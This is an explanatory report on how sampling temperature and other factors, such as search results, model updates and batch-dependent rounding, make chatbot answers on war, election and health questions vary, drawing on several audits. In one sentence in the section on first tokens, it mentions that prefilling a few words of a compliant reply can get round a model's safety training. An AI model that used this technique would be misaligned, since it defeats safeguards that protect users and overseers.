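# Reducing sampling randomness to stabilise chatbot answers on sensitive questions: effects on accuracy and diversity

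## How a chatbot picks its words and what temperature changes

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, the software draws one of them partly at random, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. This random draw is the most obvious reason two people can ask the same question and get different replies. The difference hardly matters for a poem or a list of holiday ideas, but if the question is about a war, an election or a medicine, one of the replies may be false.

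Some researchers therefore propose lowering the randomness for questions on sensitive subjects, so that no user gets a false answer just by chance. After auditing three chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Stochastic lies* that this "could be a promising strategy for minimizing false information spread".

### From a question to a draw

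Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model receives the user's question as a string of tokens, along with any hidden instructions and the conversation so far. Layers of arithmetic turn that string into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

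The steps so far involve no chance, because the same input put through exactly the same arithmetic yields the same probabilities. (Real services do not reproduce the arithmetic perfectly, which is why some variation remains even at temperature zero.) Chance comes in when the software picks a token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The piece that the dart hits is the next token. The software adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the software makes another random pick, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 picks.

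### Temperature, greedy decoding and the cut-offs

Decoding settings are the controls that govern this pick. The best known is temperature, written T, which changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, i is a candidate token, z_i is its raw score, and p_i is the probability that the chatbot picks it. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. Dividing by the sum over every token j in the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which can be any positive number. The name comes from statistical physics, where nearly the same formula describes how a system spreads over its possible energy states, more evenly when it is hot.

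Suppose someone asks whether Ukraine developed biological weapons to attack Russia. It did not. Suppose also that only three tokens could begin the reply, with invented scores of 1.79 for "No", 1.10 for "There" and 0 for "Yes". At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Setting T to 0.5 doubles the scores, so the exponentials become about 36, 9 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Setting T to 2 halves the scores and brings the probabilities closer together.

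| Setting | "No" | "There" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.9 (at T = 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-k = 2 (at T = 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If "No" is twice as likely as "There" at T = 1, it is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but not which token is on top. Lowering it therefore makes the chatbot pick the top token more often, even when that token leads to a false answer.

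The formula can't be used at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts a temperature of zero normally skips the random draw and always picks the most probable word. This is called greedy decoding.

The last two rows of the table show cut-offs, which remove the less probable tokens and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, both keep "No" and "There", which have a combined probability of 0.90, so the more probable of the two rises from 0.60 to 0.67 (0.60 / 0.90). The two methods can differ on other text. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability is on one token, so top-p keeps only that token, while top-k = 2 also keeps the runner-up. At the start of a story,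 hundreds of tokens are reasonable, but top-k = 2 keeps only two.

Cut-offs are used because lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less probable but never rules them out. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token answer would then be practically certain to include at least one of them, and everything written afterwards would build on it.

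### How one early draw can settle the answer

At T = 1, the model in the example picks "Yes" one time in ten. When it does, it computes its next probabilities from a text that already begins with "Yes", so the most likely continuations are the ones that usually follow an affirmative answer. That single token thus leads to a false answer several sentences long.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such turning points in the output of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They had it write one answer, replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 new endings from each replacement. In their simplest example, a question about the British head of state, a reply that first gives the current year as 2021 goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that gives it as 2024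 names King Charles. Their test for an abrupt change in the likely final answer found at least one in 43% of questions from a general-knowledge exam, 32% of trivia questions that need several facts, and none of the questions about coin flips. These figures are rough because each set had only 30 questions, but abrupt changes were far from rare in the first two sets.

Later work attributes much of a reply's outcome to its first words. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how language models fail to recall facts, cites research in which a model's commitment to an answer could be traced to the first token, and notes that supplying a few opening words of a compliant reply is enough to get round a model's safety training. But the opening does not always matter this much. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems,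 gives an example where replies opening with "Convert" and "Initially", only the nineteenth and twentieth most probable first tokens, reached the same correct answer as those opening with the two most probable. Random sampling does damage when the possible tokens lead to different answers, but often they lead to the same one.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it can miss the model's most likely answer. For example, a model asked whether a claim is true might start its reply with "Yes" (probability 0.40), "No" (0.35) or "There" (0.25), where "There" always continues into "There is no evidence". Asked many times at T = 1, the model denies the claim in 60% of its replies, but greedy decoding picks "Yes" and affirms the claim every time.

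The answer a chatbot gives at temperature zero can differ from the one it gives most often when sampled. On one trivia question in data from Bigelow and colleagues, the most common final answer across many sampled continuations was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney. But around its thirty-fourth token, the greedy (temperature-zero) reply wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain day in 1972, and continuations sampled from that point on also settled on Mia Sara.

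### Why chatbots keep some randomness

Always picking the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, works poorly for long texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. A decoding method that searches for the most probable overall text soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full set of probabilities produced gibberish, so the researchers invented top-p. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reported that 43% of the word sequences in greedily decoded text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.

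Those models were weak by today's standards, and better training has fixed much of the problem in ordinary chat models, but it has reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open-weight reasoning models (models whose files anyone can download) on competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of its responses and the largest in 37%. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the smaller models still wrote more than they needed to, and the researchers regard temperature as a stopgap for faults in what the models had learned.

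These percentages may not hold for a short factual reply about a war, because the problems were hard, the working was long, and the harder problems produced more loops. But the finding is relevant to any chatbot that reasons before it replies, and makers advise accordingly, usually suggesting temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default at 1.0 for developers who build on their models.

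The other reason is that people like variety. *Stochastic lies* notes that fully repeatable output would be more predictable and so, arguably, less engaging. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows the effect of temperature with a request for an unconventional cat name. Three tries at T = 0.2 all gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame", while three at T = 1.4 gave "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews".

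### What counts as a good answer to a sensitive question

A sensitive question is one where a wrong or one-sided answer can do harm. The case for steadier answers depends a good deal on the kind of question.

Some sensitive questions concern a settled fact surrounded by disinformation, such as whether Ukraine fabricated the massacre at Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. It did not, and the audited chatbots consistently rejected the claim that it did. If one reply in twenty repeated that claim, removing that reply would make the answers more accurate without losing anything useful.

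Other questions have a true answer that nobody knows precisely. *Chatbot prompts and corresponding baselines appendix* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) lists all 28 questions in the audit with the answers treated as correct. One question is how many Russian soldiers had died between February 2022 and August 2023. The researchers accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000, a range from American to Ukrainian estimates. The chatbots' figures ranged from 34,000 to 300,000. A setting that made every reply give the same figure would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. A good consistent answer would state the range and whose estimates they are.

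People who agree on every fact can still disagree on questions of values, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory in return for peace. The audit included only questions with a clear factual baseline, so its results cannot show what effect steadier answers would have on questions of values.

The lines between these kinds are not always clear. The audit marked a chatbot wrong if it said the war in Ukraine began in 2022 and left out 2014. That is defensible, but it depends partly on what "the war" means. The correct answer to the question about American biolabs in Ukraine is yes, because the United States supports laboratories there, but "yes" alone invites the false conclusion that they make weapons.

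Three measures apply to repeated answers, and they can change independently. Consistency is how far the answers agree in substance, even if they are worded differently or are false. The New Mexico page shows a model's answers at three temperatures to a question about the origin of the Japanese name "Kannon". The sentences differ, but the core derivation is the same each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues for keeping randomness, calls this semantic stability. It distinguishes this from output that is identical to the last bit, and from output that varies from reply to reply while the proportions of the different answers hold steady.

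Accuracy is the share of answers that match a baseline of established fact. The baseline for a casualty count may be a range, and accuracy does not apply to pure questions of values because they have no baseline. Diversity is the range of different answers, views or framings across many responses. Diversity about whether the Bucha massacre happened is error, but losing diversity on questions of territory and peace would mean that millions of users receive the same view.

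Lowering the temperature can make replies more consistent but less accurate. Suppose two of the scores for the three opening tokens are swapped, so that "Yes" now has 0.60 and "No" has 0.10, and assume again that "There" leads to a denial. The model then affirms the biological-weapons story in 60% of replies at T = 1, 78% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Accuracy falls from 40% to zero as the replies become perfectly consistent. With the original scores, the same changes in settings cut false replies from 10% to 2% and then to none.

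Training rewards a model for matching the text it learned from, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical of that text. Aboulalaâ stresses that this does not make it correct. A widely repeated falsehood can be very typical, and so can an outdated fact. A model whose training text ended in 2021 could name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state in every one of a thousand answers.

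## Measuring how much answers to the same question vary

Because a single reply can't show how consistent a chatbot is, researchers run audits in which they ask the same questions several times and compare the replies with an answer key and with one another. *Stochastic lies* describes the audit that led to the proposal to reduce randomness on sensitive subjects. In October 2023, the researchers questioned three chatbots with built-in web search: Perplexity, Bing Chat (now Microsoft's Copilot) and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. Their figures are now out of date, but later audits follow much the same steps.

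### From questions to a disagreement score

For the audit, three of the authors, who study Russian disinformation, wrote 28 questions in English based on false claims that the Kremlin had often used during the war. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether NATO planned to invade Russia. They agreed on a baseline answer to each question and found sources to support it.

Some baselines needed extra rules. One question asked who was responsible for the crash of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Makhortykh and colleagues accepted any answer that blamed Russia, whether it named the army, the intelligence services or Russian-backed separatists. Without that rule, if one reply named the army and another named the separatists, only one of them might have been counted as correct.

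Next, four people each typed all 28 questions into all three chatbots, producing 336 answers (28 × 3 × 4). They opened a new chat for every question so that earlier messages could not affect the answer. They worked at about the same time, from the same range of IP addresses at the University of Bern, to keep news events and location from causing differences.

Two coders then classified the answers as matching the baseline, partially matching it or not matching it, following the *Codebook appendix for "Stochastic lies"* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024). They coded missing answers, irrelevant answers and answers in the wrong language as "no response". They also noted whether each answer mentioned the Kremlin's version of events and whether it called that version false.

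Coders can differ too, so both coded a shared sample, and the researchers computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that both coders put in the same category, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance. If they agree on 89% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.39 / 0.50, or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The audit's kappa was 0.78 for accuracy, 1 for mentions of the Kremlin's version and 0.96 for debunking it. The coders agreed well overall, but least on accuracy, which matters most here. When a coder judges two equivalent answers differently, the error looks like variation in the chatbot's answers.

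Finally, the researchers compared each chatbot's runs in pairs using Hamming loss, which here is the share of questions on which two runs received different codes. If the codes differ on 7 of the 28 questions, the Hamming loss is 7/28, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when all the codes match, to 1, when none do. Four runs make six pairs, so each chatbot gets six scores.

### What the 2023 audit found

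Over the four runs, 73% of Bard's answers fully matched the baseline, compared with 64% of Perplexity's and 56% of Bing Chat's. These averages don't show how much the answers changed from one run to another. Two runs of Perplexity differed on only 3% of the questions, but two runs of Bing Chat differed on 53%, or about 15 of the 28.

One question was whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces began fighting in 2014. In one run Bard correctly answered that it had not, but in another it described genocide as a realistic possibility. Two people asking Bard the same question at about the same time could thus have received opposite impressions of a central piece of Russian propaganda. Two runs of Bard also differed on half of the questions in whether the answer debunked the Kremlin's version.

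The 53% figure, however, is the highest of 18 scores (six pairs for each of three chatbots), so it describes the worst case. It also counts a change from "match" to "partial match" as heavily as a change from true to false. On the question of when the war began, for example, an answer that presented 2022 as a consequence of 2014 was a full match, while one that gave the two dates as separate events was a partial match. The difference between those answers adds to the Hamming loss, even though a reader learns nearly the same thing from both. The score therefore doesn't support the researchers' claim that users would receive fundamentally different interpretations in more than half of cases.

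### The case for less randomness, and the gap in it

The researchers considered built-in randomness the most likely cause of the variation, since a chatbot can give different accounts of the same events when its temperature is above zero. Removing every false claim from the training text is nearly impossible, because even fact-checks repeat the claims they debunk. The chatbot therefore still assigns some probability to false continuations, and sampling them less often looks like a practical remedy.

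The researchers also had reason to think that companies could do this, because guardrails, the rules and filters that companies put around a model, already seemed to work for some of the questions. They also cited work by Goodman and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed accurate on medical questions over time. They suggested reducing randomness for other subjects too, including the 2024 American presidential election, but acknowledged that guardrails would need frequent updates, test questions in several languages and constant monitoring.

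But the audit does not show why the answers varied. The researchers used the public chat windows, never changed the temperature, and kept Bing Chat in its "balanced" mode throughout. All three chatbots also searched the live web, so two runs may have drawn on different pages, and lowering the temperature would not make a search engine return the same ones. Four people asked the questions, and the researchers could not rule out that the chatbots tailored their answers to each person. Separating these possible causes, and others inside the computing service, takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

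The same team's follow-up, *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024), repeats the proposal and goes further, presenting less randomness as a way to ensure consistently accurate answers. But in the 2023 audit, all three chatbots often departed from the baseline on whether the conflict in eastern Ukraine was a civil war, and less randomness could just make them repeat such errors more consistently.

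The follow-up's results show how much accuracy can change for reasons other than temperature. The team asked the 28 questions again in May 2024, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Perplexity's accuracy in English rose from 61% to 96%. Accuracy in Russian fell from 56% for Google's Bard to 25% for Gemini, which had replaced it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the temperature changed over those seven months, but the products changed in many other ways.

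However, the follow-up did not measure variation between runs, so its smaller changes are hard to interpret. The English accuracy of Google's chatbot rose by 11 percentage points, or three questions out of 28, but even the two most similar runs of Bard in 2023 had differed on about three questions.

### How many times to ask

If a chatbot answers a question falsely with probability p, and each run is independent, the probability that n runs produce no false answer is (1 − p)^n. When the answer is false 20% of the time, this probability is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, for four runs and about 0.035 for fifteen.

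| How often the answer is false | Missed by 2 runs | Missed by 4 runs | Missed by 15 runs | Missed by 30 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 299 |

Four runs are enough to detect a chatbot that answers a question falsely about half the time, but they miss most rare falsehoods. When all four answers to a question are correct, the true rate of false answers could still be as high as 53% (at that rate, four correct answers in a row would happen 5% of the time). Rare falsehoods matter on services with hundreds of millions of users, and lowering randomness should be better at removing them than at removing common ones.

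*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a guide to auditing how chatbots handle election questions, recommends far fewer runs, with a minimum of two per question, each in a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation. Two runs can reveal that a chatbot's answers vary widely, but they are too few to show that its answers are stable.

An audit that measures only a chatbot's average accuracy doesn't need to repeat questions if it asks enough of them. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers about voting from six models in June 2026, asking each question once per model, state and language. In English, 89% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, while four of the other models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 such questions per model, chance differences between runs would typically shift a score by about four points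 at most. GPT-5.5's lead over those four is therefore real, but the order among the four may be due to chance.

A single run provides little information about any one question, as the authors caution. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. One run cannot show whether a voter who asked again would have received the same wrong date or the right one. Less randomness could help only if asking again would have produced the right date.

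### The war in Ukraine, asked again in 2025

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 on 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in all. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Two runs of the same chatbot disagreed on an average of 3–4% of questions for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and 17% for Gemini.

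These numbers look far better than the 53% of 2023, and the researchers suggest that better models and different questions may be part of the reason. Differences in method also make the drop look larger than it is. The 2025 figures are averages over all pairs of runs, while 53% was the figure for the worst pair. The 2025 coders also recorded only whether an answer supported the false claim, so a shift from a full to a partial match could no longer count as disagreement.

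Gemini's figures also suggest that many of its false answers came from questions it sometimes answered correctly, where less randomness could make a difference. Gemini supported disinformation in 13.5% of its answers. If a question has probability p of getting a false answer, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If p had been 13.5% for every question, two runs would have disagreed 23% of the time. If all the false answers had come from a few questions that Gemini always got wrong, the runs would never have disagreed. The observed 17% is closer to the first case, though with only 13 questions this is a rough indication.

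### Elections and politics in 2026

Overall results can stay steady even when individual answers change. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. The share of recommendations going to each party was practically identical in both rounds, but only 85% of respondents received the same party both times. The output was therefore reliable for studying the model's political bias, although a voter had roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting a different recommendation on a second try.

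In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on the United States, from −5 to +5. Each configuration scored the actions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October, before the American midterm elections, with each run in a fresh chat and the second straight after the first. The two runs gave the same action opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. These judgments have no factual baseline, so the results measure only consistency.

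Answers differed more between chatbots than between runs of the same chatbot. Two runs of the same Claude or Gemini configuration on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, and two runs of Mistral by 0.55. Answers from different chatbots mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Lowering sampling randomness would reduce the differences between runs but leave those between chatbots in place.

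Repeats on a single day also miss changes in the service. Vasilyev identified three such changes during the month, and users could see little or no sign of them. On six days, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave a later training cutoff date than normal, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Answers also differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, most likely because the 40 actions appeared in a new random order each day.

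*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers the 2024 election season, included questions whose correct answers should stay the same, such as the date of the election, to separate changes in the model from changes in the news. If the answer to such a question changes, the likely cause is the model or the service around it.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) shows how an unannounced change can disrupt an audit. The organisation, which works on election administration, found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers collected in early 2026. Partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written election summaries with bare lists of links. All 79 answers collected through an account with a history of reading election-sceptic material were lists of this kind. They contained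 no claims that could be wrong, and they ruined the planned test of whether Google tailored its answers to that account.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) uses a design from November 2026 that separates the effect of personalisation from other variation in answers. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's own account received every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The two answers with memory off show how much replies vary without that memory. Any additional difference between answers with and without memory is the effect of personalisation.

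Two AI models rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), and were not told which answers had used memory. In preliminary results, personalisation added about 0.1 points to the ordinary difference between two answers, and on average the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. This effect is small, but the difference could be large in single cases. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Personalisation therefore adds variation to political answers today, and a lower temperature would not reduce it. These results do not settle what happened in 2023, when the chatbots were different products.

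### Health questions, and the problem of the yardstick

Two health audits from 2026 came to rather different impressions of how steady chatbots are, mostly because they measured different things.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether the virus can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding. They asked both models each question 30 times at a temperature of 1, and another 30 times in each of five rewordings. They compared the answers using software rather than human coders. The software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, average consistency was between 0.93 and 0.97.

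Thirty runs per question is a much better sample than four, but the scale makes the similarity scores look higher. The researchers converted them from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so two unrelated texts with a raw score of 0 would get 0.5. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 are 0.86 and 0.94 on the original scale. A more serious weakness is that each score covers a whole answer. Two long replies about breastfeeding and bird flu may share nearly all their vocabulary and background and still differ on whether it is safe to continue breastfeeding. The researchers state that they measured consistency and left accuracy for later work by experts.

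They also found that GPT-5's answers were more alike across rewordings than across plain repeats. This surprising result may be due to their averaging the 30 answers to each version before comparing versions. Averaging removes much of the variation between single runs, but a user sees a single run rather than an average.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and asked each one three times, in fresh sessions, through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets software query a model directly. They then listed the clinical concepts each answer introduced, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. They compared pairs of answers using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers name six tests each and share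 four, they name eight different tests in total, so the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5.

Repeated answers to the same question had an average overlap of about 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4, so roughly a third of the clinical concepts in a pair of answers appeared in only one of them. These differences are not necessarily errors, because several tests may be reasonable for one complaint. But a chatbot could suggest a test to a patient in one conversation and not mention it in another.

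With web search on, two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question shared most of their clinical content but only 17–18% of the web pages they cited. The chatbots in the 2023 audit also searched the web, so this supports the suspicion that some of their disagreement came from finding different pages.

How much answers vary also depends on whether a system is used through its API or a chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on standard test questions and found that repeated answers agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat window. Repeated answers therefore disagreed about two-thirds more often in the chat window (5.2% against 3.1%). On one test of common-sense reasoning, the gap in agreement for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 18 percentage points. Researchers who want to control the temperature generally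 have to use the API, so their experiments may start from a steadier system than the one the public uses.

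## Finding the causes of variation, including those that remain at temperature zero

A chatbot's answer can change because of the random draw of tokens, different search results or a new version of the model. The arithmetic behind the token probabilities can also vary slightly between runs, so answers can differ even at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature affects only the random draw, so its benefit depends on how much of the variation the draw causes.

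### Holding one thing fixed at a time

Hydari and Iqbal list the places where variation enters an AI system, with a way of controlling each. For a chatbot that answers questions about a war or an election, their list suggests this order of tests:

| Step | What the tester does | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the retrieved text | Saves the pages from one search and supplies the same text in every run, with the same hidden instructions and no memory of past chats | If disagreement falls, changing search results or memory caused part of it |
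| 2. Fix the model version | Requests a dated version of the model, not a name that always points to the newest one | If disagreement falls, model updates caused part of it |
| 3. Set the temperature to zero | Turns off the random draw | If disagreement falls, sampling caused part of it |
| 4. Repeat | Asks the same question many times, both within minutes and over several days | Any disagreement left comes from the arithmetic or from changes that the company has not announced |

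Temperature comes third because a chatbot with search still on can read a different page and give a different answer, even at temperature zero. The tester may then wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference.

The tester measures disagreement before the first step and again after each one. In a hypothetical case, two runs disagree on 20% of questions in normal use, 11% with the pages fixed, 10% with the version fixed as well, and 3% at temperature zero. Fixing the pages removes nine percentage points of disagreement, and setting the temperature to zero removes seven. These shares are approximate because the causes interact. A different web page can make two answers almost equally likely where one was clearly favoured before, and random sampling may then select either.

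The first three steps generally require an API or an open-weight model, so the 2023 audit of public chat windows could not take them.

### Why the order of addition matters

To compute a token's score, a chip adds thousands of numbers. It stores only a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 would give 1000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would then compute 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

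Real chips have the same problem on a smaller scale. Many language models run in a number format called BF16, which is precise to between two and three decimal digits. More precise formats have the problem too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis Horace He published with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, a program got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

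A common explanation for why the order would change between two runs is that a graphics chip does many additions at once, and the order depends on which of its cores finishes first. He tested this by having a chip multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times. The results were identical to the last bit. A chip gives the same result each time it does exactly the same work, although a different chip or software version may give a different result.

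But a chatbot service rarely gives the chip the same work twice. To save time, it groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the software divides the additions among the chip's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. Each core can compute whole sums on its own when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum across several cores and combines the results. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, and therefore the rounding.

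As a result, the same question can get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This happens because the number of other people's questions, not their content, changes how the chip does its sums. He considers this the main reason that nearly all services give varying answers at temperature zero, and notes that it also affects services that run on other kinds of chip.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

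Usually the difference changes nothing. Greedy decoding picks the top token whether its probability is 97.1% or 97.2%. The danger is a near-tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded one while running the same question twice under greedy decoding:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
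| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know", which led "have" by almost six percentage points, and the second continued with "have". A rounding error could remove even a lead that large. The gap between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, rounding the score for "know" down by one step was enough to change the word.

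The same step hardly affects a confident prediction. When a token's score changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.125, a token at 50% moves by about three percentage points, as "know" did, while a token at 99% moves by about 0.1 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in practice. They ran each exam question 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions, using models from four companies and four kinds of chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably, and the changes grew with batch size. The changes were similar in size across models and chips, although the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. How often a model's answers change therefore seems to depend mainly on how many close calls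 arise and how long the answers are.

This also suggests a quick check for auditors. Fu and colleagues point out that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how likely an answer is to change between runs. If a reply begins with "No", which had a probability of 47%, and "Yes" had a probability of 46%, the reply could easily have begun with "Yes" instead.

Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly two replies then diverge. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 350 prompts from real chatbot conversations, first one at a time and then with other requests arriving alongside. The two replies to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but in most pairs the second difference followed almost immediately. This measures only exact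 wording, not substance.

Horace He's best-known test shows that the first difference between replies can be harmless. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of the city.

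When two answers to a sensitive question are almost equally probable, one of them may be false. If a model gives nearly equal probability to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether Ukraine developed biological weapons to attack Russia, it could deny the story to one user and affirm it to another, even at temperature zero.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable, and what it costs

To remove the variation, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the chip's calculation routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new routines are slower. A job of 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of them.

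LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the approach and built on it. Gond and colleagues later found that SGLang's repeatable mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. The repeatable mode also slows requests that don't need it. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 had to use the slower routines, and total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

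LLM-42, their own system, lets the rounding errors happen and corrects the few that matter:

1. The model writes a short run of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. The system recomputes those tokens together in a block of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of the additions, so this check gives the same result every time.
3. If the tokens match the check, the system releases them to the user.
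4. At the first mismatch, the system keeps the token from the check, discards everything after it and lets the model continue from there.

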